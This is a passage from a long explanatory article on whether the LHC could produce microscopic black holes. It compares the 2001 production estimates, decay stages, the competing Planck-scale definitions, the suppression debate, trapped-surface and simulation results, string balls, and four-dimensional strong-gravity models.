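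The two papers' headline rates agree less closely than they seem to. Giddings and Thomas counted only holes heavier than 5 TeV, while Dimopoulos and Landsberg counted every hole heavier than the Planck scale, and most of theirs would be close to that minimum. For a Planck scale of 1 TeV, "more than 10⁷" was also an understatement. Landsberg's December 2001 follow-up, *Discovering New Physics in the Decays of Black Holes*, gives a cross-section of 15 nanobarns for this case, or 450 million holes a year. The two papers also define the Planck scale differently, so 1 TeV means a different strength of gravity in each.

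### Four stages of decay

Giddings and Thomas divided the life of such a hole into four stages.

1. **Balding.** The new horizon is lopsided. It settles into a smooth, rotating shape by emitting gravitational waves, in roughly the time light takes to cross the hole. The hole also sheds most of the electric and other charges that it took over from the partons. Calculations for head-on collisions in four dimensions give an energy loss of about 16 percent, and Giddings expected more in off-center collisions.

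2. **Spin-down.** Most partons that form a hole do not meet head-on, so the hole spins rapidly. It begins to emit Hawking radiation, at first mainly particles that carry away its rotation. In four dimensions this stage takes about a quarter of the remaining mass.

3. **Schwarzschild phase.** The hole no longer rotates and has the simple form that Karl Schwarzschild described in 1916. It emits particles of every kind in all directions and grows hotter as it shrinks. Most of the mass disappears in this stage.

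4. **Planck phase.** When the mass has fallen to about the fundamental scale, Hawking's calculation no longer applies. Giddings and Thomas expected the remainder to break up into a few particles with energies of around a TeV each.

The percentages come from four-dimensional calculations, and Giddings and Thomas called for new ones with extra dimensions. In the projections by Ahmad and colleagues for three extra dimensions and a scale of 1 TeV, the heaviest black hole that the data could rule out falls from 11.8 to 7.7 TeV if 35 percent of the energy escapes during balding. The last three stages depend on Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed from any black hole.

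### What the detectors would record

Gravity acts on all particles alike, so a hole should emit every type that is light enough. Dimopoulos and Landsberg assumed roughly equal probabilities for the sixty or so particles of the Standard Model, counting varieties such as the colors of quarks separately. About 10 percent of the emitted particles would then be charged leptons (electrons, muons, taus and their antiparticles) and 2 percent photons. Giddings and Thomas included the effect of each particle's spin, again using four-dimensional results, and obtained 72 percent quarks and gluons, 11 percent charged leptons and 1 percent photons. Each energetic quark or gluon turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles.

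For a 10 TeV hole with six extra dimensions, Giddings and Thomas predicted about fifty particles with typical energies of 100 to 200 GeV. The particles would fly out in all directions because the hole would usually move too slowly to throw them all forward. Ordinary collisions, by contrast, mostly produce a few jets and seldom add an energetic lepton or photon. Most of the hole's energy would be visible, since only neutrinos and gravitons would escape the detector. Heavier holes would be larger and therefore colder, so they would release more particles with less energy each, the opposite of what one would expect from a more energetic collision.

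Experimenters still look for this pattern. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) looked for events with many energetic jets, leptons and photons, and found no sign of black holes.

Dimopoulos and Landsberg wanted to use the decays to count the dimensions. The temperature T of a hole depends on its mass M according to

log T = −log M/(n + 1) + constant,

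so a graph of log T against log M is a straight line whose slope gives n. If the mass doubles, the temperature falls by 21 percent with two extra dimensions and by 9 percent with six.

To test the method, they simulated 100 inverse femtobarns of LHC data. They selected events with a total mass above 1 TeV and at least four energetic particles or jets, one of them an electron or photon above 100 GeV, and grouped the events by mass in steps of 500 GeV. They calculated each hole's mass by adding up the energies of its decay products. They estimated its temperature by fitting Planck's formula for the spectrum of a hot body to the energies of the electrons and photons, which detectors measure most precisely. They left out particles whose energy exceeded half the hole's mass, because the final decay, which no theory could predict in detail, would affect those most.

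The method worked well if the Planck scale was low. At 1 TeV, the uncertainty in n, the number of extra dimensions, was between 0.01 and 0.07. At 3 TeV it was 0.1 for two extra dimensions but nearly 4 for seven, and at 4 TeV the fit failed for five or more. Dimopoulos and Landsberg add in a longer version, part of the workshop report *The Beyond the Standard Model Working Group* by Azuelos, Gunion and colleagues, that other collider signals depend on the total volume of the extra dimensions and so cannot be used to find n without an assumption about the dimensions' relative sizes. A successful fit would also have been the first experimental test of Hawking radiation.

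### A 5 TeV hole under two definitions

Take a hole of 5 TeV, a Planck scale of 1 TeV and six extra dimensions. Dimopoulos and Landsberg use the horizon radius

r = (1/(√π M_P)) × [(M/M_P) × 8Γ((n+3)/2)/(n+2)]^(1/(n+1)),

where M_P is their Planck scale and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For n = 6, the factor that contains Γ is 11.6. Multiplying it by 5 gives 58, whose seventh root is 1.79, and dividing by √π gives a radius of 1.0/TeV, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters. Each of the two partons carries 2.5 TeV, which corresponds to a wavelength scale ħc/E of 8 × 10⁻²⁰ meters, so, unlike in ordinary gravity, they can fit inside.

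The temperature is

T = (n + 1)/(4πr),

or 0.55 TeV in energy units, about 6 × 10¹⁵ kelvins. In ordinary gravity, as *Black Holes in Theories with Large Extra Dimensions* observes of the same example, the temperature would be thirty orders of magnitude higher. The hole would then be hot enough to radiate particles with far more energy than it contains, so the description makes no sense without strong gravity.

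Dimopoulos and Landsberg estimate the number of particles as M/(2T), which gives 4.5, so the hole decays into four or five. This rule is rough because it comes from averaging 1/E over the spectrum. Dividing the mass by the average energy, which is about 3T, gives only three particles. The lifetime formula in the longer version of their paper gives about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ seconds. That formula counts only the light a hot body would emit, so including the other types of particle would shorten the time.

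With the same inputs, Giddings and Thomas's formulas give a radius of 3.4/TeV, a temperature of 0.16 TeV and an entropy of 27. Entropy is a measure of the number of internal states, and they use it as an estimate of how many particles the hole emits. Most of the discrepancy comes from how the papers define the Planck scale. Let G_D be the gravitational constant in all D dimensions. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the three definitions are:

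- Dimopoulos and Landsberg: M_P^(n+2) = 1/G_D
- Giddings and Thomas: M_p^(n+2) = (2π)ⁿ/(4πG_D)
- Giudice and colleagues: M_D^(n+2) = (2π)ⁿ/(8πG_D)

Giddings and Thomas's scale is close to M_D, only 9 percent higher for n = 6. Dimopoulos and Landsberg's definition leaves out the powers of 2π, which matter more as dimensions are added. A scale of 1 TeV in their definition corresponds to an M_D of 1.12 TeV for n = 2 but 2.65 TeV for n = 6. With six extra dimensions and the scale set to 1 TeV, G_D is about 4,900 times larger in Giddings and Thomas's definition than in Dimopoulos and Landsberg's. The radius of a black hole of a given mass grows as the seventh root of G_D, so it is about 3.4 times larger.

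The table applies the same formulas to both cases.

| Property of a 5 TeV hole, n = 6 | M_D = 2.65 TeV (Dimopoulos–Landsberg scale of 1 TeV) | M_D = 0.92 TeV (Giddings–Thomas scale of 1 TeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass divided by M_D | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Horizon radius | 1.0/TeV (2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ m) | 3.4/TeV (6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ m) |
| Parton cross section πr² | 1.2 nanobarns | 14 nanobarns |
| Temperature | 0.55 TeV | 0.16 TeV |
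| Particles, from M/(2T) | 4.5 | 15 |
| Entropy | 8 | 27 |

Even with identical gravity, the papers would give different numbers of particles, because the entropy is 1.75 times M/(2T) when n is 6. The larger difference is physical: gravity in the right-hand column is strong enough for a 5 TeV hole to be a fairly ordinary black hole, while in the left-hand column the mass is less than twice M_D and the object may not be a black hole in the usual sense.

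### Limits that the authors set

Giddings and Thomas proposed tests for when general relativity and Hawking's theory should apply. Emitting one particle must hardly change the hole's temperature, and statistical fluctuations, which are about 1/√S for an entropy S, must be small. In their example, the fluctuations are 19 percent at 5 TeV and 13 percent at 10 TeV. The hole must also last much longer than ħ/(Mc²), the shortest time associated with its mass in quantum mechanics. They estimated very roughly that it would last ten times this minimum at 5 TeV and twelve times at 10 TeV.

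None of these tests gives a sharp threshold. Giddings and Thomas called the choice of threshold subjective and gave rates for both masses. Since those rates differ by a factor of 24,000, the choice affects their prediction far more than the unknown factor in the cross section does. They also concluded that the LHC would probably not make black holes if the Planck scale was above a few TeV. If the Planck scale is 3 TeV, five times that scale is 15 TeV, which is more than the energy of the whole collision.

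Dimopoulos and Landsberg were more willing to extrapolate. They acknowledged that their formulas strictly hold only when a hole is much heavier than the Planck scale, and that the LHC would mostly make light ones. They expected string theory to produce effects near that scale that nobody could calculate. They left out rotation, charge and the gradual heating of the hole because corrections for these might be smaller than the unknown effects. They still expected the absence of small couplings and the equal treatment of different particles to hold.

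That is plausible for a rough estimate of the rate, but it only weakly supports the more ambitious numbers. Dimopoulos and Landsberg wrote that the LHC could detect a handful of holes for a Planck scale of up to 9 TeV. With six extra dimensions, this corresponds to an M_D of 24 TeV, so every hole the LHC could make would be lighter than the scale at which gravity becomes strong. Later in 2001, Giddings raised this objection against a cosmic-ray paper by other physicists, which used the same definition of the Planck scale and counted holes from 1 TeV upward. He pointed out that, with six extra dimensions, the lightest of these had only about a third of the Planck mass as he defined it, far below the minimum of five times the Planck mass that he considered necessary.

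To simplify the problem, both pairs also assumed that the hole was much smaller than the extra dimensions. Giddings and Thomas explicitly neglected the brane's gravity, except for its role in holding the hole in place. If strings are much larger than the Planck length, collisions would produce vibrating strings before they produced black holes.

The premise that gravity becomes strong near a TeV was speculative. When Giddings asked roughly ten fellow theorists for the odds, their answers ranged from 0 to 25 percent. Experiments at the time required his M_p to be above about 0.8 TeV for six extra dimensions and 1.1 TeV for two, so the rate of one hole per second applied to nearly the most favorable case they still allowed.

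### A proposed discovery

Neither paper treated black holes as a danger. Giddings and Thomas hoped that physicists would observe black holes forming at the LHC before astronomers did so with gravitational waves. Dimopoulos and Landsberg suggested that black holes might be the first sign of strong gravity at TeV energies. In *Quantum Black Holes*, a 2005 Scientific American article written with Bernard Carr, Giddings recalled that after a few calculations "we were astounded" by the possible production rate. Landsberg proposed using the black holes as a source of other new particles. About 1 percent of the particles emitted by the black holes would be Higgs bosons, which nobody had yet detected. He calculated that physicists could discover a 130 GeV Higgs boson at the LHC in an hour if the Planck scale were 1 TeV, and in a year if it were 4 TeV.

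Giddings recalled that soon after his paper with Thomas appeared, a journalist asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and the black holes did not evaporate. He answered that quantum theory gives no reason for a heavy object to be stable unless a conserved quantity protects it, and that a small black hole has no such protection. In *Black holes in the lab?* (2002), he again wrote that any black hole the LHC made would be expected to evaporate. Svitil's *Now Under Construction*, a 2002 report for *Discover* magazine, describes him as unworried, partly for the same reason.

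Giddings also gave a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike protons in the atmosphere with collision energies of up to about 400 TeV. He estimated that, for a Planck scale of 1 TeV and a minimum hole mass of 10 TeV, these collisions already make roughly 100 black holes a year over the whole Earth. "If this weren't a safe thing to do," he wrote, "we wouldn't be here". In this short form, the argument is incomplete, because a hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and, if stable and neutral, could pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of its holes could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

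## Calculations of whether colliding particles form a black hole

The 2001 predictions assume that two partons form a black hole whenever they pass within the horizon radius r for their combined energy. At the time, theorists had studied only head-on collisions in detail. Critics argued that quantum mechanics might make the process exponentially rare, that much of the energy might escape as gravitational waves, and that most of the objects the LHC could produce might be too light to behave like black holes. Later calculations answered the first objection and put limits on the energy loss, but the doubt about light objects remains.

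### Voloshin's exponential suppression

A few weeks after the two papers appeared, Voloshin (2001), in *Semiclassical suppression of black hole production in particle collisions*, argued that πr² vastly overestimates the cross section for large black holes. One of his arguments is that, in quantum mechanics, the probability that two particles form a black hole in a given state is tied to the probability that a hole in that state decays into two particles. A hole with temperature T emits a particle of energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/T), so the probability that it puts its whole mass M into only two particles is about e^(−M/T). This is tiny for a large hole, which normally decays into many low-energy particles.

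The incoming particles could form any of the hole's internal states, and there are about e^S of these, where S is the entropy. The total probability is therefore

P ≈ e^S × e^(−M/T).

For a black hole in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, M/T is twice S, which leaves a factor of e^(−S). With n extra dimensions, the factor is e^(−S/(n+1)). Voloshin obtained the same factor from a path integral, a sum over all the ways the fields could evolve from a few particles into a black hole. He acknowledged that the thermal formula is weak here because it assumes that emitting a particle hardly changes the hole, whereas a hole that decays into two particles disappears. He still expected the exponent to be correct because the two methods agreed.

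Even if Voloshin was right, the LHC could have made black holes, though mostly light ones. In Giddings and Thomas's example with six extra dimensions, a 5 TeV hole has an entropy of 27, so his suppression factor is e^(−3.9), or about 2 percent. At 10 TeV it is about 0.02 percent. The seven million holes a year above 5 TeV in their example would fall to 150,000 at most, and the 300 a year above 10 TeV would fall to about one every fifteen years. *Black Hole Production at the LHC* applies Voloshin's suppression to the collider's production rates and also finds that they could remain observable. Voloshin exempted holes with masses near the Planck scale, for which the exponent is about 1.

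Giddings replied that exponential factors of this kind belong to processes that classical physics forbids, such as a particle's tunneling through a barrier. In his view, classical relativity makes it unavoidable that the two particles form a black hole. Voloshin (2001), in *More remarks on suppression of large black hole production in particle collisions*, answered that nobody had shown this for particles that miss each other slightly. The exponent in his formula has Planck's constant in the denominator, so the cross section vanishes in the classical limit, where that constant goes to zero. He therefore predicted that, in classical relativity, two particles moving at nearly the speed of light form a black hole only if they meet exactly head-on, or not at all. He suggested that a numerical solution of Einstein's equations could settle the matter.

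### Shock waves and trapped surfaces

Eardley and Giddings tested this prediction in *Classical Black Hole Production in High-Energy Collisions*. A parton's gravitational field flattens into a shock wave near the speed of light, and they used this wave to represent each parton. In the limiting case, which Peter Aichelburg and Roman Sexl described in 1971, the wave has no thickness, and spacetime is flat on both sides of it.

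Nothing travels faster than light, so two such waves cannot affect each other before they meet. Until then, the exact geometry is the two waves side by side. Afterward they bend and focus each other, and nobody has found an exact solution for the resulting geometry.

Physicists can use a trapped surface to prove, without that solution, that a black hole forms. Suppose every point on a closed surface, such as a sphere, emits a flash of light. Normally, the outgoing light forms an expanding shell. If gravity is strong enough, even the outgoing shell shrinks, and the surface is trapped. An apparent horizon is the outermost surface at which the outgoing shell neither grows nor shrinks. As *Black holes and the LHC* (2012) explains, an apparent horizon always lies inside a true horizon, so finding one guarantees a black hole. The proof relies on cosmic censorship, the widely held but unproven conjecture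 that gravitational collapse always hides its singularities behind a horizon.

Roger Penrose found such a surface for head-on collisions in 1974 but did not publish it. It is made of two flat disks, one on each shock wave, that share an edge of radius r. Eardley and Giddings looked for the corresponding surface in off-center collisions and found that the problem resembles one about two soap films that span the same wire loop, with a point pressing on each to push them apart. When the points are directly opposite each other, a circular loop gives both films the same slope all the way around. When the points move sideways in opposite directions, the loop has to bend to keep the product of the two slopes constant along it, which is possible only until the points are too far apart.

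Eardley and Giddings solved the problem exactly in four dimensions. A trapped surface forms for impact parameters up to 0.80r, where r is the horizon radius, so the cross section is at least 65 percent of πr². A black hole therefore forms even when the particles miss each other by most of a horizon radius, which contradicts Voloshin's classical prediction. They also showed that one can shift the surface away from the shock waves into a region of weakly curved spacetime, where quantum gravity should have little effect.

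A classical result does not by itself give a quantum probability. But if a classical solution exists, it should dominate the path integral that Voloshin used, and the shock-wave collision is such a solution. *Quantum Production of Black Holes* (2002) expands the path integral around this solution and obtains a cross section of about πr², without the exponential factor.

Voloshin also argued by contradiction against the cross section πr². If it were correct, two colliding particles could emit many gravitons, which would collide in pairs and make many small black holes. He estimated that the total cross section for this process would grow exponentially with energy, which quantum mechanics does not permit. Rychkov (2004), in *Topics in Black Hole Production*, repeated the calculation and found that Voloshin had overestimated one integral. With the correction, the cross section for making additional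 small holes does not grow with energy, while that for a single large hole grows as the energy squared in four dimensions. Voloshin published an erratum in 2005.

Rychkov also dealt with an apparent conflict between the shock-wave picture and quantum mechanics. A proton in the LHC's beam has no precise position, and its wave spreads over a region about as wide as the beam, vastly larger than any black hole it could make. Under Einstein's equations, energy spread that widely would not form a hole. Rychkov therefore divides the wave into many packets much smaller than r. Each pair of packets represents a separate possible collision, so he can calculate which pairs form a hole and add their probabilities. The sum is again about πr².

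### How the results depend on the number of dimensions

With extra dimensions, the soap-film problem has a known exact solution only for head-on collisions. *Black hole formation in the grazing collision of high-energy particles* (Yoshino and Nambu, 2002) solved it numerically for up to eleven total dimensions. *Improved analysis of black hole formation in high-energy particle collisions* (Yoshino and Rychkov, 2005) then searched for apparent horizons at the latest moment for which the geometry is known. Some horizons form between the waves' first contact and that moment, so the new search found black holes at larger impact parameters.

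The table gives both sets of cross sections in units of πr². The largest impact parameter is calculated from Yoshino and Rychkov's cross section. The last column gives Eardley and Giddings's lower limit on the share of the collision energy that remains in the black hole after a head-on collision.

| Extra dimensions (n) | Cross section, Yoshino and Nambu | Cross section, Yoshino and Rychkov | Largest impact parameter | Smallest mass, head-on |
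|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.84r | 71% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 1.24r | 67% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.15 | 1.47r | 64% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 2.52 | 1.59r | 62% |
| 4 | 1.64 | 2.77 | 1.66r | 61% |
| 5 | 1.74 | 2.95 | 1.72r | 60% |
| 6 | 1.82 | 3.09 | 1.76r | 59% |
| 7 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 1.79r | 58% |

All these cross sections are lower limits, because a horizon might form later in collisions where neither search found one. With extra dimensions, the formula πr² is therefore too small, by a factor of at least three when n is 6. Yoshino and Nambu noticed that their largest impact parameter is always close to 1.5 times the horizon radius for the energy of just one of the particles. In ordinary gravity, halving the energy halves the horizon radius. With six extra dimensions, halving the energy only reduces the radius to 91 percent, so the particles can capture each other from farther apart.

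By contrast, the share of the collision energy that is sure to end up in the black hole falls as the number of dimensions rises, because more of the gravitational field lies far out in the extra dimensions. The share is also smaller in off-center collisions. In four dimensions, Eardley and Giddings's lower limit falls from 71 percent of the energy in a head-on collision to 45 percent at the largest impact parameter.

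At the LHC, the lost energy could reduce black-hole production more than the larger target area increases it. If a hole with n = 6 kept only 59 percent of the energy, a 5 TeV hole would require a parton collision of 8.5 TeV. Giddings and Thomas's cross section falls by a factor of 27 when the minimum mass rises only from 5 to 7 TeV, and a threefold gain in target area would not make up for that loss.

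The true loss is probably smaller than these limits allow. For head-on collisions in four dimensions, the trapped surface permits a loss of up to 29 percent, but Peter D'Eath and Philip Payne's direct calculation of the gravitational waves gives 16 percent. Yoshino and Rychkov expect a comparable reduction in any number of dimensions. For ten total dimensions, they mention two approximate calculations by others, which give 8 percent and 0.001 percent, and they consider the second result unlikely. However, *Transplanckian bremsstrahlung and black hole production* finds more radiation than earlier estimates, by several powers of the particles' Lorentz factor (their total energy divided by their rest energy).

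Near-misses are the most uncertain case. *Black holes, TeV-scale gravity and the LHC* (Winstanley, 2013) cites four-dimensional calculations in which about half the energy is radiated away. *Missing energy in black hole production and decay* (Gingrich, 2007) discusses simulations by Frans Pretorius and Deepak Khurana, which suggest that nearly all the kinetic energy might escape when two black holes only just merge. Because most collisions are off-center, Gingrich calls this radiation perhaps the largest uncertainty in the classical cross section. *Black holes at accelerators* (Giddings) roughly estimates the total energy loss at 15 to 40 percent.

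### Simulated collisions

A shock wave is the gravitational field of a particle moving at exactly the speed of light, which a particle with mass never reaches. In *Ultra Relativistic Particle Collisions*, Choptuik and Pretorius (2009) doubted that results for this limit had to apply to real collisions. They also questioned the hoop conjecture, because a single particle can have any amount of kinetic energy without becoming a black hole, since an observer moving with it sees it at rest. Kinetic energy therefore does not gravitate as mass does, and a black hole can form only through the interaction of the two particles' fields.

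To test this, they solved Einstein's equations on a computer for head-on collisions in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. They modeled the particles as boson stars, which are stable lumps of a hypothetical field held together by its own gravity. They chose boson stars because earlier simulations had shown slower ones passing through each other, so the model was not biased toward collapse. Using black holes as the particles would have biased it, because black holes that collide closely enough form a larger black hole at any speed.

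Each star was about twenty times larger than its own horizon radius. For such stars, the hoop conjecture predicts a black hole at a Lorentz factor of about 10. The outcome changed with speed as follows:

- **Lorentz factor 1** (a fall from rest): the stars merged into one larger boson star.
- **1.15:** they passed through each other.
- **2.75:** they passed through each other, but their gravity compressed them so strongly that they then exploded.
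- **4:** a horizon formed and swallowed most of the field.

The threshold was 2.9, plus or minus 10 percent, which is less than a third of the predicted value. At that threshold, about two-thirds of the energy was kinetic. Choptuik and Pretorius concluded that such collisions form black holes regardless of what the particles are made of.

East and Pretorius (2012), in *Ultrarelativistic Black Hole Formation*, repeated the test with a different kind of matter and higher speeds. They used balls of fluid, whose pressure resists collapse, with Lorentz factors from 8 to 12. The balls were forty times larger than their horizon radius, so the hoop conjecture predicted that a black hole would form above a Lorentz factor of about 20. In the simulations, the threshold was 8.5 ± 0.5. Just above it, two separate horizons formed after the balls had met, and a third then enclosed both.

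The threshold is low because each ball acts as a gravitational lens for the other. East and Pretorius traced the paths of particles through the field of one fast-moving ball and found that the field squeezed them to about a quarter of their original radius, making them dense enough to form a black hole. At a Lorentz factor of 10, gravitational waves carried off 16 percent of the energy, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. This agrees with the shock-wave calculation and is close to the 13 percent that *The high-energy collision of black holes in higher dimensions* (2019) reports for fast head-on collisions between black holes in four dimensions.

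Higher speed does not always make a black hole more likely. *Black hole formation in relativistic Oscillaton collisions* (2019) simulates collisions between oscillatons, which are related to boson stars. Some pairs that form a black hole when they fall together from rest do not form one at moderate speeds, because they pass through each other before they can collapse. At higher speeds, black holes form again. This effect occurs at speeds where the matter's own behavior still affects the outcome, and LHC partons are far more relativistic than any of these model particles.

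None of these matter simulations includes extra dimensions. *Exploring New Physics Frontiers Through Numerical Relativity* (2014) explains that simulations in five or more dimensions are more prone to numerical instabilities. *Numerical relativity in higher dimensions* (2013) describes what was then the most advanced study of off-center collisions, in which Okawa and colleagues simulated collisions between black holes in five dimensions. The holes merged at impact parameters below 3.6 horizon radii when they moved at 40 percent of the speed of light, and below 3.3 at 60 percent. At higher speeds, the simulations could not locate the limit. The evidence for the case closest to the LHC, with several extra dimensions and partons at nearly the speed of light, therefore still comes mainly from calculations of trapped surfaces.

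### The threshold for thermal black holes

Most of the work described so far assumes that the collision energy is far above M_D, the fundamental Planck scale. Meade and Randall (2007), in *Black Holes and Quantum Gravity at the LHC*, argued that this condition would rarely, if ever, hold at the LHC. They wrote that even if M_D was as low as a TeV, the collider was unlikely to make black holes that decay thermally into many particles.

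One of their criteria is that the wavelength of each colliding particle should fit within the horizon radius. If the two particles have a combined energy E, each has a wavelength of 4πħc/E. Using M_D as Giudice and colleagues define it, the condition requires the following minimum masses:

| Extra dimensions | Minimum mass | For M_D = 1 TeV | For M_D = 3 TeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (warped) | 9.1 M_D | 9.1 TeV | 27 TeV |
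| 2 | 7.2 M_D | 7.2 TeV | 22 TeV |
| 4 | 5.2 M_D | 5.2 TeV | 16 TeV |
| 6 | 4.2 M_D | 4.2 TeV | 13 TeV |

At an M_D of 3 TeV, the energy needed to form a black hole is below the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV only in the case with six extra dimensions. Even then, each parton would need about 90 percent of its proton's momentum. Energy lost to gravitational waves would raise the requirement further.

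The condition is stricter than requiring r to exceed 2ħc/E, which is each particle's wavelength divided by 2π. For example, the partons that form the 5 TeV hole with six extra dimensions and a Planck scale of 1 TeV have a wavelength of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters. They fit within the horizon radius under Giddings and Thomas's definition of the Planck scale, which gives 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters, but not under Dimopoulos and Landsberg's, which gives 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters.

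The exact threshold is unknown, and a factor of 2π in the criterion changes it greatly. But other estimates, such as Giddings's minimum of five times the Planck scale, also put it well above M_D. In *Black Holes at Accelerators*, Webber considered whether a hole would have time to behave thermally. With more than two extra dimensions, the time between emissions would be shorter than the time light takes to cross the hole's radius, so the hole would hardly have time to settle between emissions. With more than four, its lifetime could be close to ħ/(Mc²), even for masses well above the Planck scale. Webber concluded that such an object has no real independent existence as a black hole.

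High-energy partons are so scarce that most collisions above M_D would be only slightly above it. An object formed at these energies has little entropy and would decay into few particles. Meade and Randall therefore considered final states with two particles more likely than the many-particle bursts described in most studies. Strong gravity would then produce more jet pairs at large angles to the beams than expected. Banks and Fischler had predicted the opposite for much higher energies, where black holes would swallow the partons that otherwise produce such jets.

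### String balls and quantum black holes

Near the threshold, what a collision produces depends on the unknown theory of quantum gravity. String theory offers one possibility. Strings have a typical length, and general relativity no longer describes a black hole once its horizon is smaller than that. In *String Balls at the LHC and Beyond* (2001), Dimopoulos and Emparan proposed that collisions at lower energies would produce string balls, which are long, tangled, vibrating strings. As the mass increases, a string ball turns into a black hole at about

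M ≈ M_s/g_s²,

where M_s is the energy that corresponds to the string length and g_s measures how strongly strings interact. If M_s is 1 TeV and g_s is 0.3, this happens at 11 TeV, and the LHC would make string balls over most of its range.

A string ball would decay much as a small black hole does, by emitting many kinds of particles with a thermal spectrum. But its temperature would stay near a fixed value, the Hagedorn temperature, at which extra energy makes the string longer instead of hotter. Dimopoulos and Landsberg's method of counting the extra dimensions would fail because it depends on how the temperature changes with mass. Gingrich points out that the cross section would also depend on energy differently. Webber mentions a string ball as one possible last stage of an evaporating black hole.

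Dimopoulos and Emparan also used string balls as evidence against Voloshin's exponential suppression factor. They found that the string-ball cross section matches πr² at the mass where string balls become black holes. Voloshin replied that if string theory replaces general relativity at those energies, it would also change the exponent, so the two cross sections could match in any case. The trapped-surface calculations are a better answer to Voloshin because they do not depend on string theory.

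Without string balls, the LHC might produce quantum black holes, objects with masses close to M_D that would decay into only a few particles. Even if Voloshin's argument were correct, it would not make them rare. He thought they might break conservation laws that hold in all known processes, such as the conservation of baryon number, which keeps protons from decaying. Because the LHC would make most of them from pairs of quarks, they would usually carry fractional electric charge and color, the charge of the strong nuclear force.

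No theory predicts how often quantum black holes would form, whether they would have definite masses as particles do, or how long they would last. To simulate them, physicists generally extend the formula πr² down to masses near M_D and assume that the black holes decay into two particles. These assumptions give experimenters a signal to look for, but neither follows from a calculation.

### What classical calculations can say near M_D

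Classical relativity has no Planck scale. The outcome of a shock-wave collision depends only on the impact parameter divided by r, so the cross section of 3.09πr² for six extra dimensions applies at 1 TeV and at the energy of a star, as long as the hole is smaller than the extra dimensions. The equations therefore give an answer for any mass, including masses at which they no longer apply, without indicating where they fail.

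Quantum mechanics limits these calculations. Rychkov once objected that spacetime is so strongly curved where the two shock waves meet that quantum gravity might change the result. He and Giddings later traced the problem to treating partons as points. Wave packets about as wide as the Planck length keep the curvature small and introduce an error of roughly the Planck length divided by the horizon radius r. This error is negligible for a large black hole. But for a black hole with a mass of five times M_D, r is only about 3 Planck lengths with six extra dimensions and 1.5 with two, so no packet can be both much smaller than the horizon and wide enough to keep the curvature low.

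Other simplifications become doubtful near M_D. Eardley and Giddings ignored the brane's gravity, which is reasonable only for holes much heavier than the Planck scale. Yoshino and Rychkov left out the partons' spin, charge and size, as *Phenomenology of Production and Decay of Spinning Extra-Dimensional Black Holes* (2009) notes. Gingrich cites work suggesting that electric charge may prevent some partons from forming a hole. East and Pretorius concluded from their simulations that general relativity reliably describes particle collisions above the Planck scale only when the energy is far above the threshold for making a black hole.

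The calculations strongly support black hole formation in collisions at energies many times M_D, with a cross section of at least πr² if there are extra dimensions. For the lighter objects that would make up most of the LHC's output, the calculations neither establish nor rule out that a horizon forms. If M_D is near a TeV, a safety argument therefore cannot rely on the LHC being unable to make black holes.

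## Models with strong gravity at collider energies and no extra dimensions

Black holes could form at a collider without extra dimensions if some other mechanism made gravity strong enough. In 2007 and 2008, theorists published three proposals that put a fundamental energy scale near a TeV in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. One of them leaves gravity too weak to make black holes at the LHC. The other two predict black holes there but require about 10³² undiscovered kinds of particle. A model with large extra dimensions contains a similar number of gravitons, so it is debatable how far these two proposals are an alternative to extra dimensions.

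### A field that makes gravity weak

Calmet and Hsu (2007) proposed in *TeV gravity in four dimensions?* that Newton's constant depends on a field φ that resembles the dilaton of string theory. The strength of gravity is proportional to 1/φ², so a large φ makes gravity weak. The field settles at roughly M/√λ, where M is the fundamental mass scale of the theory and λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. If M is 1 TeV and λ is about 10⁻³¹, φ is a few times 10¹⁸ GeV, which reproduces Newton's law.

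Nothing explains why λ is so small, so the model replaces one unexplained number with another. Once a small λ is chosen, known quantum corrections would keep it small. Calmet and Hsu also had to assume that the unknown theory of quantum gravity adds no terms that would shift φ, although no symmetry forbids them.

Inside a collision, φ keeps its large value, so partons attract each other as weakly as Newton's law predicts. Calmet and Hsu concluded that trapped surfaces would not form and that the LHC would not make semiclassical black holes. They still expected other strong effects near a TeV. For example, if particles are tiny strings, two of them might form a bound state that decays much as a quantum black hole would. The model therefore does not meet the first condition for a disaster, even though its fundamental scale is within the LHC's reach.

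### The species bound

Dvali (2007), in *Black Holes and Large N Species Solution to the Hierarchy Problem*, argued that a large number of particle species forces gravity to be weak at long distances. Suppose there are N species of mass m, and particles of each species can appear or disappear only in pairs. Whether the number of particles of a species is odd or even is then a conserved charge. The argument, which leaves out numerical factors, has four steps:

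1. Drop one particle of each species into a large black hole. The hole now holds N charges. They produce no ordinary force outside it, but quantum interference could reveal them, so they cannot simply vanish.
2. The hole evaporates. Its temperature is about M₄²/M, where M₄ is the four-dimensional Planck mass and M is the hole's mass. It can hardly emit particles of mass m until its temperature reaches m, and by then its own mass has fallen to M₄²/m.
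3. The remaining energy is enough for at most M₄²/m² particles of mass m.
4. The hole must return all N charges before it disappears, so N cannot exceed M₄²/m².

The Planck mass must therefore be at least √N times the mass of the species, apart from a logarithmic correction. If N is 10³², the species can be no heavier than about 1.2 TeV. Dvali suggested that the new species might be 10³² copies of the Standard Model that interact with ours only through gravity.

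The proof assumes that the charges are exactly conserved, that the species outlive the hole, and that the hole radiates as Hawking calculated and leaves no remnant. Without Hawking radiation, a hole could keep its charges forever and the bound would not follow. Anyone who uses this argument to support strong gravity at the LHC therefore cannot also assume that black holes are stable, which a disaster would require.

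The bound applies to the masses of the species, but black holes at the LHC also require gravity itself to change. Dvali and Redi (2007), in *Black Hole Bound on the Number of Species and Quantum Gravity at LHC*, argued that it must do so at or below the energy

Λ ≈ M₄/√N.

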